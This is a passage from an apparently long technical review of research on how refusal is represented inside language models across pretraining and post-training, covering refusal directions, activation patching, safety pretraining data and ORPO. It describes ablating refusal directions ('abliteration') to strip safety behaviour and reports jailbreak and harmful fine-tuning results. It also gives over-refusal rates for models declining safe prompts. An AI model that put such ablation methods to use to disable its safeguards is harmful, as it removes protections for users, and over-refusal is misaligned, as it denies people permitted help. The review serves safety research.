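The contrast with truthfulness, whose direction hardly changed in post-training, is also weakened by differences in method. Du and colleagues found the truthfulness direction by giving every model the same plain statements. For refusal, they used simple "User" and "Assistant" labels for the base model and the official chat templates for the others. In the Llama models, they also took the refusal direction from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct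 model. These differences could explain some of the apparent change in the refusal direction, but not all of it, because in Gemma both refusal directions came from the last token and the transfer still failed.

### Following OLMo-3 through training

Most developers release only a base model and a chat model, but Ai2 also releases checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Reblitz-Richardson used 25 of them to follow OLMo-3 7B from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

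The moral subspace, the small set of directions that capture moral content, formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity to its form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and this similarity later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then rotated the subspace by about 41°, which reduced its similarity to the base model's version to 0.757. That similarity stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

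The refusal direction changed much more. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model from the same harmful and harmless requests used for the chat model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, or an angle of about 81°. Across 13 checkpoints from the third stage of pretraining, the base model's direction stabilized, but its cosine similarity with the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

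Reblitz-Richardson used random directions that vary as the model's activations do to estimate how large the cosine would be if the base model's direction were unrelated to the chat model's. In 95% of cases, it was below 0.070. The measured cosine was 0.155, about twice that, so the paper concludes that the base model has a weak precursor of refusal.

How much a high cosine similarity tells us depends on how the activations are spread. Suppose two-dimensional activations vary ten times as much horizontally as vertically. A typical random direction drawn to match that spread might be (10, 1), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the horizontal axis but only 0.10 with the vertical one. A high cosine with the horizontal axis would therefore be unremarkable, while the same cosine with the vertical axis would be strong evidence of a connection.

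The threshold of 0.070 may be too low here, because both refusal directions come from the last template tokens, where unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.41. It may still be correct, because the chat model's refusal direction lies where activations vary least, like the vertical axis in the example. If 0.41 is the right threshold, the cosine of 0.155 is no evidence of a precursor. The overlap is small under either threshold, since the part of the chat model's direction that lies along the base model's accounts for only 2.4% of its squared length (0.155² = 0.024).

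The low cosine could also have come from noisy estimates. If the choice of prompts strongly affected each direction, two estimates from the same model would disagree, and the cosine between models would be too low. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by repeatedly splitting the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half and computing the direction from each half. The resulting reliability, $\rho$, was 0.99 in both models. The standard correction for noise then barely changes the result:

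$$\frac{0.155}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{base}}\,\rho_{\text{chat}}}} = \frac{0.155}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.16$$

This split-half check rules out sampling noise but not a systematic error that affects both halves alike, such as one caused by the chat template.

The paper's main contrast, between 0.999 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal, exaggerates the difference. The 0.999 compares checkpoints within pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the model before and after post-training. Like should be compared with like:

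| | Late in pretraining, compared with the final base model | Base model compared with chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Refusal direction | 0.93 rising to 1.0 | 0.155 |

Both representations are stable by the end of pretraining. Post-training changes both, but it rotates the refusal direction about twice as far as the other (81° versus 41°).

Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content by averaging over the tokens of a text, but measured refusal at a template token. After post-training, the chat model must prepare its reply at that token, so directions unrelated to refusal might also change a great deal there. A useful control would be to extract a direction for something unrelated to safety, such as the topic of the request, at the same token in both models.

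*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) adds a causal test on released OLMo checkpoints. The base model seldom refused, and ablating its refusal direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. Ablation had a much larger effect after DPO and the later stages, although the direction stayed roughly the same. The stages differ in both data and objective, so the comparison can't show what caused the increase. The base model's result is also less informative because there were few refusals for ablation to remove.

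### What the base model already has

Pretraining plausibly teaches a model to recognize harm, while post-training builds most of the decision to refuse. This would reconcile these findings, and it fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. It would also explain why probes for harm work on base models, while refusal directions from base models usually fail in chat models.

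The chat model's refusal direction can also make base models refuse. On this account, post-training mainly connects recognizing harm to refusing and makes that connection reliable. The connection could be new even if both abilities existed before post-training.

The evidence that harm recognition comes from pretraining is good but indirect. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that neurons linked to refusal in chat models already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and that post-training seems to change when they become active. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the neurons may partly track style. The OLMo-3 checkpoints give cleaner evidence of stability, but for moral content in general rather than harm specifically. The harm direction overlaps only partly with the moral subspace, so one could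 be inherited from pretraining while the other changed.

Two results would count against the reconciliation. The first would be finding that the harm direction changes as much as the refusal direction when researchers use the same tokens, the same template and prompts matched for wording, since harm recognition would then be no more inherited than refusal. The second would be finding that the refusal direction from a base model pretrained without any chatbot refusals removes most of the chat model's refusals. Qwen comes close to the second result, but it is a poor test because its pretraining data is suspected of including instructions or chatbot answers.

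Changing the pretraining data would be a more decisive test. If models pretrained on very little text about harm still learned the same harm signal from ordinary post-training, the signal would not have to come from pretraining. Researchers have begun to change pretraining in related ways, but they have mostly measured what the models say rather than what happens inside them.

### Putting safety into the pretraining data

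In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness and used a language model to rewrite some of the harmful text as explanations that put it in context. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into educational text about why the behavior is wrong. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages to help the model distinguish them from other text.

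Before any post-training, the model with these changes gave harmful completions 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard base model. After both had the same kind of safety tuning, their rates were near zero and hard to tell apart. Further training on school mathematics problems raised the standard model's rate to 38.8%, while the rate for the model with all the changes was about 8%.

Maini and colleagues added the changes to the data step by step and measured each model after the mathematics training:

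| Pretraining data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with the view that models learn to recognize harm during pretraining, since they could hardly learn that from text that never mentions harm. But filtering also narrowed the range of text, which may have caused the five-point difference.

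The refusal conversations resemble the examples that developers normally use in SFT, but here the model saw them in pretraining. If such a model had a refusal direction before post-training, that would show that this kind of data can teach one, but not that ordinary web text does. Asking whether refusal comes from pretraining or post-training can therefore mean asking at which stage the model learns it or from what kind of text, and these experiments separate the two.

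Maini and colleagues intended the tag to give safe and unsafe content distinct internal representations, but their evidence for this is behavioral. After the mathematics training, the model gave harmful responses about 8% of the time if it had learned the tag during pretraining, compared with about 30% if it had learned the tag only in fine-tuning. The stage therefore affected how well the behavior lasted, but these results don't show whether it also changed the representations.

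### Teaching the model to judge what it has written

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that making the data safe is not enough, because a model can infer harmful things from harmless text. Li and colleagues showed this in a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. The training text gave each drug's effects but never answered questions about which drug would cause a given harmful effect. Under attack, the model still gave such answers 30.6% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed every mention of harmful effects, this rate fell close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 73.5% to 53.9%. A filter that removes what a model needs to infer harm may therefore also remove useful knowledge.

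Li and colleagues instead inserted short safety labels into the pretraining text. After each segment of up to about 100 words, a small classifier added the label "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category of harm for unsafe text. The text ended after an "Unsafe" label. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept the same format in SFT. The finished model labels its own answer as it writes and can stop if the label is "Unsafe".

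To isolate the effect of pretraining, Li and colleagues compared this model, which learned to write verdicts in both pretraining and SFT, with one that learned to write them only in SFT. The model trained on verdicts in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. It was also less likely to stop giving verdicts under attack, and it kept giving them for longer during further training on harmful examples. The advantage in recognizing unsafe responses held in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the models that learned verdicts only in SFT improved quickly with size.

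This is evidence that early training can improve a model's ability to recognize harm. It is weaker evidence that timing matters, because the model with verdicts in pretraining was also trained on far more of them. A model trained on equally many in a longer SFT stage might do as well.

Training safety into a model from the start doesn't make it permanent, since the protection also depended on the developer's control over later training. In the main tests, the developer could mix a few of the model's original SFT examples into any new training data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without these measures, the rate of harmful responses after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

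Li and colleagues measured only outputs. Their method might also change how the model produces a refusal internally, since its written verdict is already in context when it either continues or stops. Such a model could depend less on a refusal direction at the template tokens and more on attention to the word "Unsafe", but testing this would require ablation or patching.

### The last slice of pretraining

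Timing is easier to isolate when every model sees the same amount of data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B partly trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, discussion of norms and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and DPO.

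After SFT, the two models behaved almost identically. The web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model refused 88.2%. DPO then trained both to prefer helpful answers, which lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. These figures exclude test prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a similar effect. Both models learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and only 6.1 in the safety-text model. The task rewarded neither refusing nor complying, so the loss was a side effect of learning arithmetic.

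Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same safety text and filtered web text, in equal amounts but opposite orders. DPO reduced refusal of the unsafe requests in XSTest by 34.8 points in the model trained on safety text last and by 50.7 points in the one trained on it first. The model trained on safety text last also lost less refusal on the two other tests. Because the models differed only in the order of their training text, the position of the safety text caused the difference in refusal.

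The safety-text model probably didn't just memorize refusal phrases, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. But the safety-text model also refused more harmless requests that looked risky, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. The safety-text model retained a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to identify harm.

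The effect may also be small in fully trained models. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint that had already seen about 4 trillion, the protection fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The safety text equaled about 0.01% of the earlier training data, instead of 1%. The contrast between web and safety text also appeared in Pythia 1B at a similarly early point in training, so it is not specific to OLMo.

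Unlike the other two pretraining studies, this one also reports some internal measurements, though from only one training run per condition. DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text models by almost exactly the same amount, and their activations moved by similar amounts. Something from pretraining affected how well refusal lasted, but measuring activations along the refusal direction, the usual way to study refusal, didn't cleanly separate the two models.

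The difference could lie in the harm signal, in the connection between harm and refusal, or in parts of the network that DPO disturbed in only one model. Since all the models came from the same checkpoint, researchers could directly compare their harm and refusal directions before and after DPO. If the safety-text model had a different harm signal but the same refusal direction, that would support the idea that pretraining shapes how a model recognizes harm, while post-training shapes its decision to refuse.

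Pretraining may also affect whether refusal can be isolated as a single direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studies 12 chat models built from three base models, all pretrained with the same data recipe. In all four chat models built on one of the base models, no candidate refusal direction passed the usual selection checks until the researchers dropped the limit on side effects for harmless prompts. This happened in only one of the eight built on the other two. Since the recipe was the same, the difference probably came from chance variation between pretraining runs, which post-training did not erase.

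## What changes when only the post-training method or data changes

Chat models from different developers usually differ in both their base models and their post-training. Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by training copies of one base model in different ways and comparing them. The copies share an architecture, pretraining data and activation coordinates, so cosine similarities between their refusal directions are meaningful.

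Nguyen and colleagues post-trained Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods each, producing nine models. If the base model determines how refusal works internally, it should work similarly in all three versions of Llama. If the method determines this, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models trained with the same method should resemble each other. The base models differ in more than architecture, however, so differences between them can't be attributed to architecture alone.

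### Three ways to teach refusal

One method was ordinary SFT on 20,000 example answers. Of these, 16,000 were responses to everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and 4,000 were responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions.

Reasoning-augmented SFT also trains the model to imitate example answers, but each answer begins with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. When asked how to make a bomb, the Gemma model trained this way first wrote, between two tags, that the question was harmful because such a device could kill people, and then refused.

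The data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to write the chains. The paper's own experiments on Llama-2 7B show how much the chains can change behavior. After ordinary SFT, the model gave harmful answers to 39.7% of harmful requests, averaged over several ways of disguising them. Safety examples lowered this to 26.0%, reasoning chains to 28.5%, and both together to 7.6%.

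The third method was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to fix a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model only on people's preferred answers, the rejected answers became more probable too, because nothing in SFT penalizes them. ORPO adds a penalty. Let $P(y)$ be the model's average probability per token for an answer $y$, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the better and worse answers. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

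$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log\frac{R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{P(y_w)/(1-P(y_w))}{P(y_l)/(1-P(y_l))}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the better answer. The second shrinks as $R$ grows, where $R$ is the odds of the better answer divided by the odds of the worse one. DPO also compares pairs, but ORPO doesn't need the frozen reference copy of the model that DPO requires or the separate SFT stage that usually comes before DPO.

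Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.5 per token and the worse one 0.2. Their odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio $R$ is 4. The imitation term is 0.69. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the value Nguyen and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022, about 3% of the total loss, so ORPO is SFT with a small correction.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the nine models and their base models on harmful requests from WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, most of them disguised in some way, and used Llama Guard to judge whether the answers were harmful. They measured over-refusal as the share of safe but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that a model declined, and detected refusals by matching common refusal phrases.

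| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | Base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
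| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | Base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO led to the fewest harmful answers in every model, although its lead over reasoning training on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error in Qwen. SFT caused the most over-refusal in every model. Reasoning training almost eliminated over-refusal in Gemma but not in Llama, so even a method's effect on behavior depended on the base model.

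### Where the directions point

Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction at every layer of each model, using Arditi and colleagues' prompts. In all three model families, each post-training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods, but the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning training.

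The model families differed in how the directions changed with depth. In Gemma, all three directions moved closer together in layers 13 to 21, and then the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions moved closer together in the middle of the network. The directions converged least in Llama.

To check that the choice of prompts wasn't responsible, they recomputed the directions on resampled prompts. The new directions had cosines above 0.9 with the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, where the cosines were between 0.7 and 0.8. Low cosines between methods in those layers are therefore partly noise.

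Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning chains produce a different kind of refusal, but a simpler explanation may be where they read the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues read refusal directions at the end of the prompt, just before a typical chat model starts to refuse or answer. At that point, Gemma and Qwen models trained on reasoning chains write a tag that opens their reasoning, whether or not the request is harmful. If Nguyen and colleagues read the direction at the same place, they compared models about to refuse with models about to begin a reasoning chain.

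Other evidence suggests that the decision does come later in such models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a model's choice to refuse or comply varies much less when its written reasoning is held fixed, so the decision isn't settled before the reasoning starts. The direction at the end of the prompt may carry a signal of harm before the model has decided whether to refuse.

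Llama is a partial exception. After reasoning training, it often refused plainly harmful requests immediately, without a tagged reasoning chain, yet its direction still differed from the others, so answer format can't fully explain the difference in Llama.

### Which components do the work

To find the layers that matter most for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, replacing one layer's activation on a harmful prompt with its counterpart from a harmless prompt. Let $L$ be the model's raw score for its likeliest refusal word minus the score for its likeliest compliance word. The effect of the replacement is

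$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one, and the replacement lowers the 4 to 1. Then $\Delta$ = (−3)/(−10) = 0.3, so that layer accounts for 30% of the difference. If the replacement raises $L$ instead, $\Delta$ is negative, meaning the original activation was suppressing refusal.

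Testing each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads this way on 256 pairs of prompts would be slow, so they used attribution patching to estimate the effects of individual components in the five most influential layers. This method multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of $L$, the rate at which $L$ changes as the activation changes. One backward pass gives estimates for every component. They then measured the exact effects of the MLP blocks and the five heads with the highest estimates.

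| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | Late MLPs, promoting refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Which components most affect refusal depends on both the base model and the training method. Qwen relied on MLP blocks under every method, and its most influential head under ORPO had an effect of only +0.19. In Llama, an attention head that works against refusal had the largest effect under SFT, but MLP blocks had the largest effect when the training included reasoning chains or preference pairs. The head's effect weakened from −0.33 under SFT to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. In Gemma, the effects were spread evenly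 across components except after reasoning training, when attention heads had almost no effect (−0.09 to +0.08).

In Nguyen and colleagues' view, reasoning training produces the same type of circuit in all three models, dominated by MLP blocks. But the leading block promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen are also the models that consistently write a tagged reasoning chain before answering. Their late MLP blocks may be promoting that tag over a refusal word, in which case the suppression would be weak evidence of whether the models eventually refuse.

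The procedure is also biased toward MLP blocks. It tests them directly but tests a head only if the approximate method ranks it highly, and that method often got even the sign of an effect wrong. It also compares a whole MLP block with a single head, although each Llama layer has 32 heads that could matter together.

All the components in the table are in the last fifth of their networks, the region that Arditi and colleagues excluded when choosing refusal directions. Patching tends to favor late layers because the activation there already contains most of the finished answer.

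Nguyen and colleagues steered the reasoning-trained Gemma toward refusal by adding its refusal direction. This worked better at the layers where the direction was longest than at the layers that patching had singled out. On a WildJailbreak sample, it lowered harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2% at the layers with the longest direction, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the layers identified by patching. SFT models of Gemma and Qwen showed the same difference. The late components probably express a decision that earlier layers have largely determined.

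The effect of steering on general ability depended on the base model. Steering hardly changed Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it reduced Llama's to between 0% and 4% under all three methods, even at half the strength used in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and general ability overlap more in Llama. But models differ in the size of their activations, so the same nominal steering strength may be much larger relative to Llama's activations.

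### Is the training objective the cause?

In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, both the training objective and the data varied, although they say they held the data fixed. The comparison still comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective than comparisons between finished chat models do.

SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT both train the model to imitate example answers, but the text of those answers differs. The most consistent result, that reasoning training gives the most distinctive direction, is therefore an effect of data. The reasoning answers are also longer, which means more training tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning itself matters or whether any long preamble would have the same effect.

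ORPO differed from SFT in its data as well as its objective. It needs pairs of answers, which the researchers built by matching the BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset. This gave 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for SFT. Apparently none came from Alpaca. If so, ORPO trained on almost three times as many safety prompts as SFT and on no everyday instructions. It also made fewer updates, about 260 compared with 470, because each method went through its data three times in batches of 128. ORPO's low rate of harmful answers could come from the data as easily as from the penalty on worse answers.

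The similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions is more surprising because the training data differed, which should have made the directions less alike. But ORPO is mostly SFT by construction, and both methods teach the model to begin a refusal immediately. A cleaner test would train two models on the same pairs, one with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and one with $\lambda$ = 0, which is plain SFT on the better answers. Any difference between them would then come from the penalty that $\lambda$ weights.

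Each of the nine models also appears to come from a single training run with the same seed. Without a second SFT run of Gemma, we can't tell whether a cosine of 0.72 between SFT and ORPO is lower than the cosine between two SFT runs would be. Repetition across base models helps somewhat. If chance alone decided which two methods were most similar, the same pair would be most similar in all three base models one time in nine.

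When Nguyen and colleagues reran the Gemma ORPO model, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance, even though they hadn't retrained it. This affects the patching results because $\Delta$ compares each effect with the gap between the harmful and harmless runs. In the earlier example, if the model also leaned toward refusing the harmless prompt, with $L$ = 3 instead of −6, the same drop of 3 would give a $\Delta$ of 3 instead of 0.3. The Gemma ORPO model also had the least stable ranking of components. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the original, compared with 0.93 for Gemma with reasoning. An unstable ranking is natural when the components have similar effects, but it means no particular component should be singled out.

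In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on more closely matched data, but they measured only behavior. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, then tested how often disguised harmful requests succeeded. The results grouped by model after 25,000 training tokens, but by 400,000 the results had begun to group by objective, with ORPO among the safest and SFT and DPO among the least safe.

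They conclude that the objective becomes the main influence as training continues. The differences are smaller when averaged over all amounts of training. For Llama-3.1 8B trained on mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO and 8.5% with SFT, with overlapping margins of error. On the three other tasks, the two were within a percentage point of each other. The preference methods also used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, while SFT did not. That can't explain why ORPO did better than DPO on mathematics, however, because both used these examples.

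### How repeated openings could narrow the refusal signal

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets examines a narrower feature of the training data, the opening words of refusals. Many refusals in safety datasets begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Labunets proposes that this repetition is one reason a single direction controls so much of refusal.

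The argument depends on how training changes activations. At the last layer, each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and the model gives a token a high score when the activation points along that vector. If a training example's refusal begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives it. Training moves the activation against the gradient, toward $w_r$ and away from the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt's activation moves toward the same vector, whatever the topic. Varied openings pull the activations in different directions.

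To measure how concentrated the result is, Labunets uses stable rank. Put a set of vectors in the rows of a matrix $M$ and find the single direction that captures as much of their squared length as possible. Stable rank is the total squared length divided by the part along that direction:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

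Here $\sigma_1^2$ is the vectors' total squared length along the direction where that total is largest, $\sigma_2^2$ is the total along the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. For the vectors (5, 0) and (5, 0), the stable rank is 50/50 = 1. For (5, 0) and (0, 5), it is 50/25 = 2. For (5, 0) and (0, 1), it is only 26/25 = 1.04, because the vectors span two dimensions but have little length along the second.

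The stable rank of the opening words themselves is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common one. If ten refusals all start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If nine start with "I" and one with "Sorry", it is 1.1, and if they split evenly between the two words, it is 2. A few unusual refusals in a dataset therefore have little effect on stable rank.

Labunets tested whether this pattern carries over to activations in OLMo 2 1B by subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation. The average of these differences is the usual refusal direction. The differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, even with 60 prompts, so most of the signal did lie along very few directions.

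To connect this to training, Labunets computed how a small training step on the first word of a refusal would change the finished model's activations. On average, these steps moved activations along the refusal direction toward refusal. Steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The changes and the refusal signal also had similar stable ranks. However, the main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56 at layer 7. The steps were also hypothetical, computed on the finished model rather than taken from its training.

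Another test grouped harmful prompts by the first words of their paired refusals. When a group's refusals began with more different words, the refusal signal had a higher stable rank and ablation had less effect. But prompts whose refusals begin with different words may also differ in topic, which alone could raise the stable rank.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data. Labunets fine-tuned the Instruct version of OLMo 2 1B to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions in every run, but varied whether the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, in equal proportions. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets used the first checkpoint in each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. Training on more first words gave a higher stable rank and made refusal harder to remove by ablating one direction. Over the course of training,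 ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 first words and up to 37.5 with 16.

Those figures amount to 22 and 15 refusals out of 40 questions. The model could already refuse before the experiment, so the fine-tuning may have extended an existing mechanism. Labunets treats the result as a case study of one small model, and the derivation covers only the first word of a refusal under SFT. Still, the architecture, objective and questions stayed the same, so the choice of opening words is the most likely cause.

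This result suggests another explanation for the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in each of 13 models. If developers all teach refusals that open with the same few phrases, their models could develop similarly narrow refusal signals even if models have no general tendency to converge. The result would also help explain why reasoning training stood out in Gemma and Qwen. When every answer begins with the same tag, the first word no longer distinguishes refusing from complying, so it can't create a refusal direction in the way Labunets describes.

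Changing the whole refusal seems to have a similar effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain why. They added ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities. After the refusal direction was removed from both versions of Llama-2 7B, the original refused 20.7% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refused 92.7%. In two small Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuning raised the refusal rate after removal from about 14% to over 90%.

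Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. But they didn't fine-tune any model on the same prompts with short refusals, so the 4,289 added safety examples could account for some of the gain. Their judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a model that writes a harmless overview and then becomes incoherent could count as refusing. Removal did make the fine-tuned models less coherent. Afterward, 89.1% of the fine-tuned Llama's answers were still well formed, compared with 100% of the original model's.

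### What later training stages keep

Nguyen and colleagues applied each method directly to a base model. Developers usually apply several methods in sequence. Ai2, for example, trained OLMo 2 1B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A method may have less effect on the refusal direction when the model can already refuse.

In this model's released checkpoints, the refusal direction changed little after SFT, but ablating it had a much larger effect after the later stages. Labunets also found that the direction's length and the stable rank of the refusal signal stayed nearly the same.

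SFT therefore seems to have set the direction in OLMo 2, and the later stages kept it, as they kept the moral subspace in OLMo-3. This limits what the difference between SFT and ORPO in Nguyen and colleagues' models can show, because preference optimization may give refusal a somewhat different direction when it is the first method to teach refusal but leave the direction unchanged when it comes after SFT.

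The later stages may have changed refusal even though the direction stayed the same. Ablating the direction had a greater effect after DPO, which suggests that the model came to depend more on it or lost some other way of refusing. Stable rank can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how the activations are spread, not how much the model relies on them.

### Training a model while disturbing its activations

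*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to refuse while every refusal direction found so far is ablated from its activations. To succeed, the model has to develop another way of refusing. The method produced several directions that affect refusal in both Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, so the number of such directions depends at least partly on training.

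Latent adversarial training also disturbs activations, but instead of targeting known refusal directions, it searches for a small change that makes the model behave badly. It then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied these changes at the fourth layer of Llama-2 7B Chat and compared the result with the original model and with a version trained under similar changes to its input vectors.

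They computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each direction. The last column shows how often each model still refused harmful requests after they ablated its own refusal direction.

| Training | Share along main direction | Share along second direction | Refusal after ablation |
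|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the refusal signal in two directions, which together held about 74% of the variation, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to scatter it. They also report that the model became more vulnerable to ablation than the original, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error for the two results, 16.9% and 20.4%, overlap. The original model also had no extra training, so it is fairer to compare the two versions trained with disturbances. Their refusal rates after ablation differ by 21 points, well beyond the margins of error.

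The three versions still had related mechanisms. The refusal direction from the latent-trained model suppressed refusal in all of them, more effectively than the other directions did. Training changed how concentrated the signal was but kept much of its direction.

These results can be compared with Labunets's because stable rank is 1 divided by the main direction's share, if that share is measured in squared length. This gives stable ranks of about 2.3 with disturbed inputs, 2.0 for the original and 1.9 with a disturbed fourth layer. Refusal after ablation falls in the same order, as Labunets's account predicts, but with three models the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The latent-trained model's large second direction barely affects its stable rank, so stable rank alone can fail to reflect a clear change in how refusal is represented.

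## What model diffing finds between base and chat models and between families

Researchers found the refusal directions described so far by sorting prompts into harmful and harmless, a method that can detect only differences related to that division. Model diffing can search more widely. In the version covered here, researchers run two models on ordinary text and conversations, learn a dictionary of features from the activations, look for features that only one model uses, and then work out what those features mean.

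### How a crosscoder compares two models

The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, which works on a single model. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a value $f_j$ for each feature $j$ in the dictionary, and nearly all of these values are zero. A decoder holds one vector $d_j$ per feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + c$$

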